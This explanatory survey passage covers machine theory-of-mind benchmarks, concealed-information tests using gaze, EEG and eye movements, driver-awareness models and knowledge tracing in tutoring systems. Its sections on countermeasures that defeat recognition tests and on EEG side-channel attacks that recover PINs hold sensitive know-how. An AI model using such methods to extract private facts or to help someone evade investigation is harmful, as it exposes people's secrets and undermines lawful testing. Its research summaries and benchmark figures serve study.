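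### Structured machine theory of mind: learning from paths

Unlike MindZero, the network that Doering and colleagues trained on simulated pedestrians learns from labels. It trains on 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians, labeled with the pedestrians' true preferences among the 24 destinations and their false beliefs about which ones are closed. During testing, it receives only the walks.

The model estimates a pedestrian's desires from ten earlier walks, and their beliefs from those ten walks and five recent ones. The part that predicts the destination receives only these two estimates and the current path. This restriction, called a bottleneck, lets researchers edit an estimated belief or desire and see how the prediction changes. For example, when Doering and colleagues replaced a pedestrian's estimated desires with those of someone looking for food, the predictions shifted toward places that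 serve food.

After half of a walk, the network predicted the right destination 36 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a rule based only on how often the pedestrian had visited each place. A Bayesian model that used the fact that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route scored 35 percent. By the end of the walk, the Bayesian model scored 93 percent and the network 56 percent, partly because the network averages over the whole path, which gives the last few steps little weight.

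The network also handled combinations of false beliefs that were absent from its training data. It correctly predicted 52 percent of destinations from complete walks, compared with 44 percent for a similar network that learned from the same labels but had no bottleneck. A network trained without the belief and desire labels predicted 41 percent.

The network estimated the beliefs themselves poorly. It correctly labeled 76 percent of the destinations as "believed open" or "believed closed", but always answering "open" would have been right at least 79 percent of the time, because no pedestrian believed that more than five of the 24 destinations were closed. Unlike that strategy, the network found some false beliefs. Its F1 score for them, which combines the share of false beliefs it found with the share of its detections that were correct, was 33 percent. A network that found half of the false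 beliefs and was right in a quarter of its detections would get the same score.

When Doering and colleagues removed the network's belief estimate, its accuracy at predicting pedestrians' destinations on the ordinary tests changed by less than one percentage point. Its success at predicting where pedestrians go is therefore weak evidence that it can tell what they believe. Removing the estimate of desires reduced accuracy much more.

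### Using a belief without being asked

A system can answer questions about others' beliefs correctly and still ignore those beliefs when it acts. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives an example from Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. GPT-4 could explain that taking turns is a good solution, but it did not take turns when it played. Riemer and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that theory of mind benchmarks are "broken" for language models. Later benchmarks distinguish between predicting others and adapting to them. One of these, *EnactToM* (2026), uses agents that must carry out tasks together.

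*BASIS* tests this with requests for help. For example, a user sees an error message saying a Python package is missing and asks an assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. Reinstalling the package would do what the user asked but wouldn't fix the error. A good assistant would check which environment is active and switch to the right one.

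In an exploratory analysis of real conversations between programmers and coding agents, *BASIS* classifies about 47 percent of the instructions as incomplete or incorrect. The agents recognized the problem and adapted in only 19 percent of these cases. Some users simply leave out a detail or a preference, so not every flawed instruction comes from a false belief.

The benchmark has 390 scenarios about software, education, culture and personal preferences. In one, a cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. InternLM, a language model, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make it blend. GPT-5 pointed out the misunderstanding and explained how to prepare the paste.

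Each model first received a request and had to describe the user's belief in one conversation and help the user in another. It then received the same request with an instruction to infer the user's belief and background and use them in its solution. The table gives average scores out of 100 across the four subjects.

| Model | Describing the belief | Solution, no prompting | Solution, prompted to infer the belief | Solution, prompted, with ten turns of conversation |
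|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 45 | 20 | 31 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 14 | 16 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 26 | 5 | 11 | 28 |

Every model did better on average when the instructions told it to consider the user's belief. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol to reason step by step, without mentioning beliefs, raised its score only from 24 to 26, so the improvement from the belief instructions did not come just from thinking longer. Supplying the user's actual belief generally improved the solutions further, and supplying a belief from an unrelated scenario made them worse. These comparisons are good evidence that the models were failing to use inferences they could make.

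Scores without prompting are also low because at that stage the model has seen only the request and what the user observed, and a message about a missing package usually means the package is missing. Ten turns of conversation give the model more evidence, which explains much of the improvement in the last column.

The user is mistaken in every scenario, so the benchmark would not penalize an assistant for questioning every request. An instruction to think about the user's belief may also hint that the belief is wrong. In the coding conversations, about half of the instructions had no such problem, and a programmer would soon tire of an assistant that doubted all of them. A fairer test would mix mistaken requests with sound ones.

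A language model wrote the users' beliefs and requests, and Qwen3.8-27B graded the models' answers, including its own. Human experts agreed with its grades on 83 to 87 percent of a sample of 300, so the grading was probably sound overall, but it could still be biased toward Qwen's own answers.

### Models beside people

The tables from *MindZero* and *BASIS* contain no human scores, so they cannot show whether the newest models read others as well as people do. Sohail and colleagues directly compared models from 2025 with people, using games. In one game, the player was an employee who decided whether to work or shirk while an employer decided whether to inspect. The employer was a program that anticipated how the player would respond to its choices. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned significantly less.

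Sohail and colleagues then told these three models to predict the employer's choice before making their own. All three improved, and GPT-4.1 caught up with the human players, but it was the only one that predicted the employer better than chance. Gemini's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were worse than chance. Groups that changed their choices more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive. Improved results in a game therefore don't prove that a model is inferring more about its opponent.

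In the other game, rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to increasingly sophisticated opponents and outperformed the human players. The opponents were again programs, with a fixed depth of reasoning. The human players had been told they were facing a real person, which may have led them to look for habits that a program doesn't have.

### Simulating minds along with the scene

Models that score poorly on *BASIS* can often infer a belief but don't do so before acting. Mental world modeling builds this step into the system. A world model predicts how a scene will change, and most world models track only physical things. *Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a woman whose mug someone moves to a cabinet while she looks away. A physical model tracks the mug to the cabinet and may wrongly predict that she will go there.

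The MENTIS system keeps a record of objects and each person's mental state. To predict what someone will do, it infers what that person can observe, simulates how each possible action would change the scene and everyone's beliefs, and picks the action that makes the most sense physically, mentally and socially. It can therefore represent actions that mainly affect someone's mind. For example, if Alice has hidden a gift in the closet and points Bob toward the kitchen, the gift doesn't move, but Bob's belief about where it is changes.

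Fei and Zhao tested a system that includes people's mental states, using eight language models and stories told in text, images and video. The full system predicted decisions best with all eight models, and removing the mental states made the predictions worse each time. Weaker models using the method could beat stronger models without it, according to *World models that ignore human beliefs predict the wrong actions* (gen-ai.news, 2026). The models still did worse than people, mostly because they were worse at predicting how the physical scene and people's minds change together.

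The benefit was largest in scenes between people, where Fei and Zhao had made behavior depend on hidden beliefs and feelings. Its size in ordinary life would depend on how often such hidden states change what people do. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to a series of events in one person's life. Its system interprets the earlier events, carries the person's mental state forward and uses it to predict behavior in the last event. An early error about the person could therefore affect every later prediction.

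### From scripted characters to real people

Kavya cannot have heard the monkey or learned from earlier rose purchases to distrust this supplier, because neither event is in her story. The monkey is in the story because it matters, whereas an assistant in a real shop would have to pick it out from everything else that happened that day. Success with scripted characters shows that a system can draw the right conclusion once someone has selected the relevant facts. Failure is more informative, because a system that can't follow a simple script is unlikely to do better with a real person.

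Success is harder to interpret when there is contamination, meaning that the test or something very similar was in the model's training data, because the model may repeat a remembered answer. The story about Sally has been in textbooks for decades, so a correct answer to it now provides almost no evidence of a model's ability. Sohail and colleagues replaced "rock", "paper" and "scissors" with the letters J, Q and Z because language models are biased toward particular moves in the familiar version. The scenarios in *BASIS* start from existing datasets, so a model that had already seen a software problem might identify its cause without thinking about the user.

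Generating new episodes prevents a model from remembering the answers, but it may still learn the regularities of the generator, as MindZero did in the grid world. Testing on a different generator, or on people, would show how much of the skill carries over.

*Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (Google Research, November 2026) describes a more realistic kind of script. Several AI agents interact, and one of them has a hidden motive. Another agent plays the user, who tells an assistant what happened and asks what that agent wanted. The researchers know the answer because they assigned the motive. Like a friend giving advice, the assistant hears only one side of the story, and the user may have misunderstood or left out something important. But AI agents still play all the people. They may express a motive in ways that language models predict well, which would make it easier for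 the assistant to infer than if a human colleague were hiding it.

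## Laboratory tests using gaze, reaction time and brain signals

Researchers can also know the right answer when they test living people, if they decide what each person learns before the test. Most laboratory tests of this kind check whether someone recognizes a face, an object or a number. Others check whether someone, often a driver, has noticed something in front of them.

### The concealed information test

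A concealed information test looks for signs that a person recognizes something they deny knowing. The examiner shows one detail of a crime among several plausible alternatives. *Eye see through you! Eye tracking unmasks concealed face recognition despite countermeasures* (Millen and Hancock, 2019) gives the example of a murder committed with a gun, in which the suspect is shown the gun along with a knife, a rope, a hammer and an axe. An innocent person has no reason to react differently to the gun, but someone who knows about the murder tends to react to it more strongly. Police in Japan conduct about 5,000 of these tests a year, using measures such as skin conductance.

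People automatically turn their attention to things that matter to them, especially when those things are rare among irrelevant ones. This is called the orienting response. Someone who tries to suppress it may also show signs of the effort, such as a slower heart rate.

The examiner asks about several details because anyone might react to one by chance. Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026) used a standard scoring method for skin conductance in *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*. Their polygraph test had four questions, each with one crime detail and four scored neutral items. On each question, a person scored 2 points if the crime detail produced the largest response and 1 point if it produced the second largest. A total of 5 or more counted as recognition. An innocent person whose responses came in random order would reach that total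 about 10 percent of the time, and 2 of the 17 innocent people in the experiment did. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more people who had the knowledge.

### Why recognition shows

Eye trackers record fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. People recognize a familiar face as a whole, often within two fixations, but inspect an unfamiliar one part by part. They therefore tend to make fewer and longer fixations on familiar faces.

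Recognition can also slow an answer, because a person who denies knowing a face has to overcome the truthful response first. Millen and Hancock describe a reaction-time test that was 98 percent accurate, but it used the same photographs participants had already studied. In another study they cite, reusing a photograph nearly doubled the effect, from 0.64 to 1.21 standard deviations. Tests that reuse photographs may therefore partly detect memory of a picture rather than knowledge of a person.

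The kind of familiarity matters for gaze too. Millen, Hope and Hillstrom (2020), in *Eye spy a liar*, asked 33 students to deny knowing either members of their own tutorial group or people whose photographs they had just memorized. Several features of gaze consistently revealed that students recognized their classmates, but they revealed recognition of the memorized faces much less consistently. An experiment with newly learned faces is therefore a poor guide to whether gaze would reveal recognition of a friend or an accomplice.

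Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, can measure the brain's response to a meaningful item. The P300 is a peak in voltage that appears about 300 milliseconds after someone sees a rare item that matters to them, such as their own name among other names. Individual responses are noisy, so a system usually combines many of them. The P300 shows that an item stood out, but not why. In some tests, people can hide their knowledge by wiggling a toe whenever they see certain neutral items, which makes those items stand out as well.

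### The mock-terror experiment

Even when people look steadily at one point, their eyes make tiny involuntary jumps called microsaccades. These jumps pause when a picture appears, and the pause tends to last longer if the picture is familiar. In *Concealed information revealed by involuntary eye movements on the fringe of awareness*, Rosenzweig and Bonneh (2020) had 13 volunteers each secretly choose one of eight men as a "terror target", then used this effect to work out whom each had chosen.

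The volunteers spent 20 minutes learning about their chosen man. They then watched the faces, surnames and home cities of all eight men flash on a screen for a hundredth of a second each, followed by other images that made them barely visible. For each volunteer, the analysis selected the man who produced the most unusual pattern of eye movements, and gave more weight to patterns that resembled the volunteer's response to a universally familiar face. It identified the chosen man for all 13 volunteers, where guessing would have been right for one or two.

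Rosenzweig and Bonneh developed part of the analysis after collecting the data, so it may fit these 13 people better than others. Without the comparison with the familiar face, the analysis found 11 of the 13 targets. However, both researchers had identified every target from graphs before they knew the answers. Even if overfitting were not a problem, 13 successes out of 13 are compatible with a true success rate of about 75 percent.

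The analysis could also assume that every volunteer had chosen exactly one of the eight men, but an investigator usually can't assume this. Rosenzweig and Bonneh therefore added 12 people who had learned nothing. When the analysis had to decide whether each person knew any of the eight men, it was right for 88 percent of the 25 people, with an AUC of 0.84. When it only had to check for one known target, the AUC was 0.98. Nobody tried to beat the test. The researchers argue that people would struggle to control their reactions to images they can barely see, but they have not tested this.

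### Attempts to beat the test with faces

Millen and Hancock showed 48 students faces one at a time and asked them to deny recognizing one of their own lecturers. They gave half the students no advice on how to hide their knowledge and told the other half to look over every face in the same order, from forehead to chin. The table shows how well four gaze features separated the lecturers from strangers, measured by AUC.

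| Feature of gaze | No advice | Fixed viewing order |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fixations on the eyes | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Share of fixations on the eyes, nose and mouth | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Average length of fixations | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Length of the first fixation | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The fixed order removed the most revealing sign but strengthened another. Longer fixations provided some evidence in both groups, but not enough to judge an individual reliably. All the students knew the lecturers, and Millen and Hancock simulated innocent suspects using the same students' responses to strangers, so the results can't show how often a truly innocent person would fail.

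People have less freedom to control their gaze during a memory task. In *Resistance of a short-term memory concealed information test with famous faces* (2023), Delmas, Ciocan and colleagues asked 75 students to memorize four faces at a time. When one was a celebrity, the students tended to look at that face first and then avoid it, probably because they needed the time to memorize the strangers. Advice to look equally at all four faces made little difference. The pattern disappeared only in a group of 15 who saw a graph of their own gaze halfway through.

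Even in that group, a classifier trained on the other participants separated famous from unknown faces with an AUC of 1. But when Delmas and colleagues labeled the faces at random as a check, the AUC for the same group was still 0.82 instead of the expected 0.5 or so, so something other than recognition was apparently raising the scores. The study also had no participants who lacked the knowledge, so it is only weak evidence that the test resists countermeasures.

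### Thieves who look innocent

In September 2026, Milosavljević, Panjevac and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to Deceive*, published an experiment that did include such people. They randomly assigned 75 psychology students to three groups of 25:

- The **guilty** group stole an envelope of checks from a professor's office. They had instructions to avoid detection but no advice on how to do it.
- The **informed innocent** group read an article that described and pictured the same details. They had instructions to respond naturally.
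- The **innocent** group knew only that a theft had taken place.

In each of 32 trials, the student read the beginning of a sentence, such as "From the professor's office, I stole", and then looked freely at four pictures for five seconds. Half the trials included a picture of the crime detail, and the other half had a control picture in its place. The informed innocents spent 25 percentage points more of the viewing time on the crime details than on the controls. The difference was close to zero for the guilty group (−0.4 points) and slightly negative for the innocents (−2.6 points).

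Milosavljević and colleagues trained four standard classifiers on 12 gaze measures, comparing two groups at a time. They trained on 48 people and tested on the remaining two, one from each group, and repeated this for all 625 possible pairs. A person counted as correctly classified if the classifier was right on more than half of that person's trials. The table gives the results for logistic regression, which best separated innocent from guilty, and the range for all four classifiers.

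| Groups compared | Correct in first group | Correct in second group | Accuracy | Range of the four classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent and informed innocent | 25 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 92% | 88–92% |
| Informed innocent and guilty | 20 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 86% | 80–88% |
| Innocent and guilty | 19 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 66% | 50–66% |

Logistic regression missed 44 percent of the thieves and wrongly flagged 24 percent of the innocent participants. When the researchers shuffled the group labels 1,000 times, the classifier did at least as well in 22 of the shuffles. This is weak evidence that it beat chance, and the result is not statistically significant after correcting for the three comparisons.

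An examiner who treated long looks at the crime details as a sign of guilt would have cleared most of the thieves and accused most of the people who had read about the theft. Even a perfect test of recognition can't show how someone learned such details. They often leak through news reports or police questioning, so a real investigator could easily accuse innocent people in the same way.

The experiment doesn't show how the thieves escaped detection. Milosavljević and colleagues did not ask them, and concede that some may have paid less attention. They checked that the informed innocents remembered the details, but assumed the thieves did because they had handled the objects. The instructions said that only one picture completed the sentence correctly, which may also have exaggerated the informed innocents' reaction, since people with nothing to hide could treat the task as a quiz and look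 at the answer.

Celniak and colleagues had obtained nearly the opposite result three months earlier, with 20 mock thieves and 19 innocent participants. Their best classifier was right about 37 of the 39, and its only errors were two thieves it classified as innocent. The thieves in this experiment tended to look *longer* at the crime details, although they too were trying to avoid detection. Milosavljević and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Celniak's team told participants to inspect all four pictures, which made avoidance harder, and showed each set three times. They also measured pupil size, which people can't easily control.

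The success may depend partly on the choice of classifier, since two other kinds reached only 64 and 74 percent on the same data. Celniak and colleagues also held out two people at a time, but they seem to have chosen each classifier's settings using the same scores they reported, which tends to inflate accuracy. The polygraph test classified 30 of 34 people correctly, after the examiner excluded five unclear recordings. It used four questions, each asked once, whereas the gaze test used seven, each asked three times, so the comparison doesn't establish that gaze is the better signal.

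A suspect can also pretend to recognize the wrong item. *Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times* treats this as a separate form of deception. In its experiment, participants reveal, conceal or fake which card they chose while another person tries to read their eyes. Milosavljević and colleagues cite a related study in which a classifier told concealing from revealing about 74 percent of the time, but its accuracy fell toward chance when faking was a third possibility.

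### Private facts from a consumer headset

*On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Martinovic, Davies and colleagues, 2012) investigated whether a malicious app could learn private facts through an EEG headset sold for gaming. The researchers showed 28 students numbers, words or pictures and ranked the possible answers by how strongly the brain signals suggested recognition. The top-ranked answer was correct for almost 60 percent of the students for month of birth (8 percent by guessing) and about 20 percent for the first digit of a PIN (10 percent by guessing).

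To compare questions with different numbers of options, they calculated how much the ranking reduced uncertainty:

r = 1 − H / log₂ K

K is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the right answer's position in the ranking. A value of 0 means the ranking is no better than guessing, and 1 means the right answer always appears in the same place, normally first. The best classifier reduced uncertainty by about 15 to 40 percent, with most results at the lower end. The 43 percent reduction for month of birth amounts to narrowing twelve months to about four equally likely ones. A 15 percent reduction for a digit would leave about seven of the ten.

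These figures are somewhat too high because Martinovic and colleagues estimated the entropy from so few people. With 28 people and ten options, pure guessing would appear to reduce uncertainty by about 7 percent. The students were also partly cooperating, since they had memorized a PIN made up for the experiment and knew they would have to enter its first digit afterward. An early attempt to identify their banks from logos failed because they recognized all the logos.

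In *Side-Channel Attacks Against the Human Brain*, Lange, Massart and colleagues later studied real PINs using a laboratory EEG cap. Eight people each supplied the four-digit code they used most, then saw it mixed with five random codes. For seven of them, a model trained on the person's own brain responses could pick out the real code. It needed 5 to 10 viewings of each code for the people whose codes were easiest to identify and 30 to 40 for the hardest. Without that training, it needed more than a hundred. The method failed for the eighth person, who said afterward that something else in the test had also been familiar to him.

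Brain signals can therefore partly reveal a PIN by moving the right code up a short list. Full recovery is much harder because a four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities. Showing each one ten times, at one per second, would take about 28 hours, and some wrong codes would look familiar too. Better sensors and classifiers could improve on these old results. Lange and colleagues were more worried about questions with few possible answers, such as which of several people someone knows. Some lawmakers have since given neural data special protection.

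### Whether a driver has noticed something

A car could warn only about hazards that the driver has missed, if it could tell which ones those were. A driver-awareness model estimates, for each nearby object, the probability that the driver knows about it. A camera inside the car shows roughly where the driver is looking, and cameras facing the road show what is there. The model also needs some form of memory, because a driver who glanced at a cyclist three seconds ago probably still knows the cyclist is there but may not know that the cyclist has since changed lanes.

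Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver who glances at a pedestrian has a 70 percent chance of noticing him. If awareness fades by 40 percent over the next five seconds, the estimated chance that the driver is still aware of him falls to 42 percent. A second glance, with the same 70 percent chance of noticing him, raises the estimate to 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.7, or about 83 percent. A realistic model would adjust these numbers for the scene, since a pedestrian in dark clothes is easier to miss.

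*MAAD* (Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of this kind, trained on road videos and the recorded gaze of 23 people who watched them. Other people judged what each viewer was aware of from where the viewer had looked, and the model learned from these judgments. But the judges could not directly observe what the viewers noticed. If a viewer looked at a cyclist without noticing her, the judges and the model would probably both conclude that the viewer was aware of her.

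Researchers can check more directly by stopping a driving simulator without warning, blanking the screen and asking drivers where the other vehicles were. But drivers may forget something they had noticed, or guess correctly, and they learn from repeated questions what to watch for. Researchers can also see whether drivers brake or steer in response to a hazard. A prompt response is good evidence that the driver noticed it, but a driver who does nothing may have seen the hazard and judged it harmless.

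A person can look directly at something without noticing it, even a large object, when their attention is on something else. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last case. Twenty of them did not report the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. It can also be a mistake to infer that someone missed an object because they never looked at it, since drivers can notice a moving car out of the corner of their eye.

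### What a positive result means

A test with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity flags 90 percent of the people who have the knowledge and clears 90 percent of those who don't. In an experiment where half the participants have the knowledge, 90 percent of its positive results are correct. If only 1 percent have it, as in the earlier example of 1,000 people and an object, about 8 percent of its positive results are correct.

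Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, shows why:

odds after a positive result = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

With a starting probability of 1 percent, the odds are 1 to 99, and the test multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, giving odds of 1 to 11. Milosavljević and colleagues' best classifier for telling thieves from innocent people would multiply the odds by only 0.56 / 0.24, or about 2.3.

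A second positive result on the 90 percent test would raise the probability from 8 to 45 percent, and a third would raise it to 88 percent, but only if the errors were independent. An innocent person who had read about the crime in a newspaper would probably test positive all three times.

The same calculation applies to a car that warns drivers about hazards they have missed. If drivers miss 1 percent of hazards, and the system correctly identifies 90 percent of the missed hazards and 90 percent of the seen ones, 11 of every 12 warnings will be about hazards the driver has already seen.

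## Student records: estimating what a learner knows

Most of these laboratory tests measure, on one occasion, what someone recognizes or has noticed. A tutoring system has more data because a student may answer hundreds of questions over a school year. Knowledge tracing uses those answers to estimate which skills the student has mastered at each point, so the system can choose what the student should practice next and when to move on. The system cannot directly check its estimates because, unlike an experimenter, it does not control what the student has learned.

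### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Corbett and Anderson introduced Bayesian knowledge tracing in 1994, and tutoring systems still use it, according to *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026). It treats each skill as either mastered or not, and tracks the probability *L* that the student has mastered it. The standard model has four parameters for each skill:

- initial mastery, the probability that a student has the skill before practicing it;
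- learning (*T*), the probability that a student who lacks the skill acquires it after a question;
- slip (*S*), the probability that a student who has the skill answers wrongly;
- guess (*G*), the probability that a student who lacks the skill answers correctly.

After each answer, the system updates *L* by Bayes' rule. Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, give the two formulas:

after a correct answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / ( L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G )

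after a wrong answer: L′ = L × S / ( L × S + (1 − L)(1 − G) )

The system then allows for the chance that the student learned something from the question:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′) × T

Suppose the current estimate is 0.40, with a slip probability of 0.10, a guess probability of 0.20 and a learning probability of 0.15.

| Answer | Has the skill and gives this answer | Lacks the skill and gives this answer | Estimate after the answer | Estimate after the learning step |
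|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 | 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 | 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wrong | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 | 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 | 0.04 / 0.52 = 0.08 | 0.22 |

A second correct answer would raise the estimate from 0.79 to 0.95, the traditional cutoff for moving a student on to the next skill. The model can also predict the chance that the next answer will be correct, which at 0.79 is 0.79 × 0.90 + 0.21 × 0.20, or about 75 percent.

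The system has to estimate the four parameters from students' answers, and different values can fit equally well. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, showed this with three sets of parameters. With the numbers above, if 40 percent of a class start with the skill and the rest guess correctly 20 percent of the time, 48 percent of first answers will be correct. The result is the same if nobody starts with the skill and everyone guesses correctly 48 percent of the time. If the slip and learning probabilities are also the same, the two classes will have the same share of correct answers on every later question. But after one correct answer, the estimated probability that a student has mastered the skill is 79 percent with the first set of parameters and 15 percent with the second. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* explains that the average curve depends on only three quantities,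 too few to determine four parameters.

In *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) replied that this is not strictly a problem of identifiability, because a system can use each student's sequence of answers as well as the class average. In the example, 36 percent of the first class would get both of the first two questions right, compared with 26 percent of the second. Enough data would therefore show which parameters are right if the model's assumptions were true. In *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro (2024) point out that, in practice, the usual fitting method can still produce several plausible sets of parameters.

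### What neural sequence models changed

Neural knowledge tracing drops the binary state that marks a skill as mastered or not. Deep Knowledge Tracing (DKT), from 2015, uses a recurrent neural network that processes a student's answers in order and predicts whether the next one will be correct. Later models such as SAKT use attention to give more weight to the earlier answers most relevant to the new question. Because one network covers all skills, it can learn that trouble with fractions predicts trouble with ratios, whereas the standard Bayesian model treats each skill separately.

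Neural models usually predict better. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) compared six models on four public datasets. On answers from the American math platform ASSISTments, the AUC was 0.57 for Bayesian knowledge tracing and 0.75 for DKT. On Korean test-preparation data, the figures were 0.57 and 0.63. The comparison probably overstates the neural models' advantage, because it used a basic Bayesian version that scored barely above chance on two datasets. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* reports that extended Bayesian models came within 0.04 of the best AUC on seven of eight datasets. Accurate prediction may not require a neural network. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), a method based on decision trees reached 0.717 on ASSISTments data, compared with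 0.720 for DKT using the same information.

The larger change is that a neural model estimates the chance of a correct next answer, whereas Bayesian knowledge tracing estimates mastery. That chance also depends on how hard the next question is, so a student who understands fractions well may have only an even chance on a very hard fraction problem. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) examined a model that treats the predicted chance of a correct answer as mastery. Its estimates fluctuated and sometimes fell after repeated practice. A version that separated ability from difficulty produced steadily rising estimates, which are more believable but don't prove that the students were learning at that rate.

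The difference matters when a system uses a cutoff to decide when students move on. When Meng and colleagues applied a cutoff of 0.80 to both kinds of model on the ASSISTments data, the Bayesian model would have moved students on in 89 percent of cases and DKT in 11 percent. A teacher who sees "80 percent" on a dashboard needs to know which model produced it.

### Specialized models and language models

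DKT and SAKT normally receive only a question's identification number. Language models can read the question itself, which might help them predict better. In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (March 2026), Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues tested this with records from an online learning platform. They trained the specialized models on 512,000 answers from 12,800 students and tested all the models on 64,000 answers from 1,600 other students. The models received each student's first ten answers and then predicted the next 40 one at a time, with the history growing at each step. Costs are for 100,000 students a year with 40 predictions each.

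| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Seconds per student | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM KT (specialized) | 72.8% | 0.67 | under 0.25 | under $2 |
| SAKT (specialized) | 72.7% | 0.67 | under 0.25 | under $2 |
| DKT (specialized) | 71.8% | 0.65 | under 0.25 | under $2 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 71.0% | 0.59 | 1,599 | $11,991 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5% | 0.53 | 128 | $1,230 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.6% | 0.53 | 3,299 | $24,741 |
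| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% | 0.58 | 3.1 | $2,322 |
| Llama 1B, no training | 33.5% | 0.25 | 1,599 | $11,991 |

F1 here is the average of the scores for predicting correct and wrong answers. Despite its name, LLM KT is a small specialized network. A language model converts the text of each question into numbers once, in advance, but does not make the predictions.

Always predicting a correct answer would have been right 66.5 percent of the time, and the best model beat that by only about six points. The specialized models also had a large advantage because they had trained on thousands of other students' answers to the same questions, so they could learn which questions were hard. Without fine-tuning, the language models had only the student's own history. Fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy to within two points of the best model's, which suggests that much of the gap comes from training data.

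The differences in speed and cost are more convincing, though Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran Llama and Qwen on an ordinary processor, one prediction at a time, which made them look especially slow. Three of the four researchers work at Eedi, a company that runs a math platform. The language models were also small or old by 2026 standards, so the study is good evidence that a platform shouldn't pay for a small language model to make these predictions, but it can't show whether the strongest current models would predict better.

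*Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) tested four larger open-weight models on a new dataset, FoundationalASSIST, which contains 1.7 million responses from 5,000 students, with the full text of the questions and the students' actual answers. On a sample in which 51.3 percent of answers were correct, the models correctly predicted whether a student would get a question right 52 to 56 percent of the time. Giving them 400 earlier answers instead of 50 made almost no difference to these predictions. The models also tended to be too optimistic. Llama 3.3 70B correctly predicted 85 percent of the students' correct answers but only 13 percent of their wrong ones, and a tutor with this bias would overlook most of the students who need help.

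### Finding the misconception behind an error

Recording only whether an answer is right or wrong discards much of the information in it. In one FoundationalASSIST question, students work out how many batches of spice mix a cook can make with 9 cups of chili powder if each batch takes ¾ cup. The correct answer is 12. A student who writes 27 has probably multiplied 9 by 3 and ignored the 4, and needs a different explanation from one who writes 1/12, who has probably divided ¾ by 9.

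Worden and colleagues therefore also asked the models to predict exactly what each student would write. The models succeeded 36 to 44 percent of the time, mostly when the student had answered correctly. They predicted only 4 to 14 percent of wrong answers. This is a demanding test, since even a student with a known misconception can make an arithmetic slip.

Conversation provides more evidence. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) used 922 online conversations between students and human tutors. In its system, a language model writes a short description of the likely misconception, a search program finds the most similar labels in a list of 546, and a language model ranks those labels by likelihood. A fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters performed best overall. Simple keyword matching put the right label first more often than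 Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when the model had to choose from the whole list at once.

In one conversation, a student had answered 14 for 7². The tutor labeled the error as confusing squaring with doubling, while the system described it as multiplying the base by the exponent. Both explain the 14, but asking for 7³ would help to separate them, because a student who multiplies by the exponent would write 21. Some of the system's other mistakes were more serious. When a student thought the gradient of a line was the point where it crosses the vertical axis, the system suggested that the student took it to be the horizontal change, a similarly worded description that calls for a different lesson.

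Mitton and colleagues used the tutor's opinion as the reference standard and kept only conversations in which the tutor considered the misconception at least 75 percent likely. This filter makes the labels more reliable but removes the cases that the human tutor found unclear.

Noticing an error and explaining it are separate abilities. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on both. Mistral 7B was the best at noticing errors in a dataset that mixed right and wrong answers, but the worst at choosing the misconception behind an error from a list of 55, with at most 26 percent correct. The best model at choosing the misconception got 54.5 percent correct, compared with about 2 percent for guessing. In conversations with simulated students, telling the tutor model the wrong misconception barely changed its measured success, so these models apparently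 made little use of the diagnosis they were given. The models in *BASIS* had a similar problem with users' beliefs.

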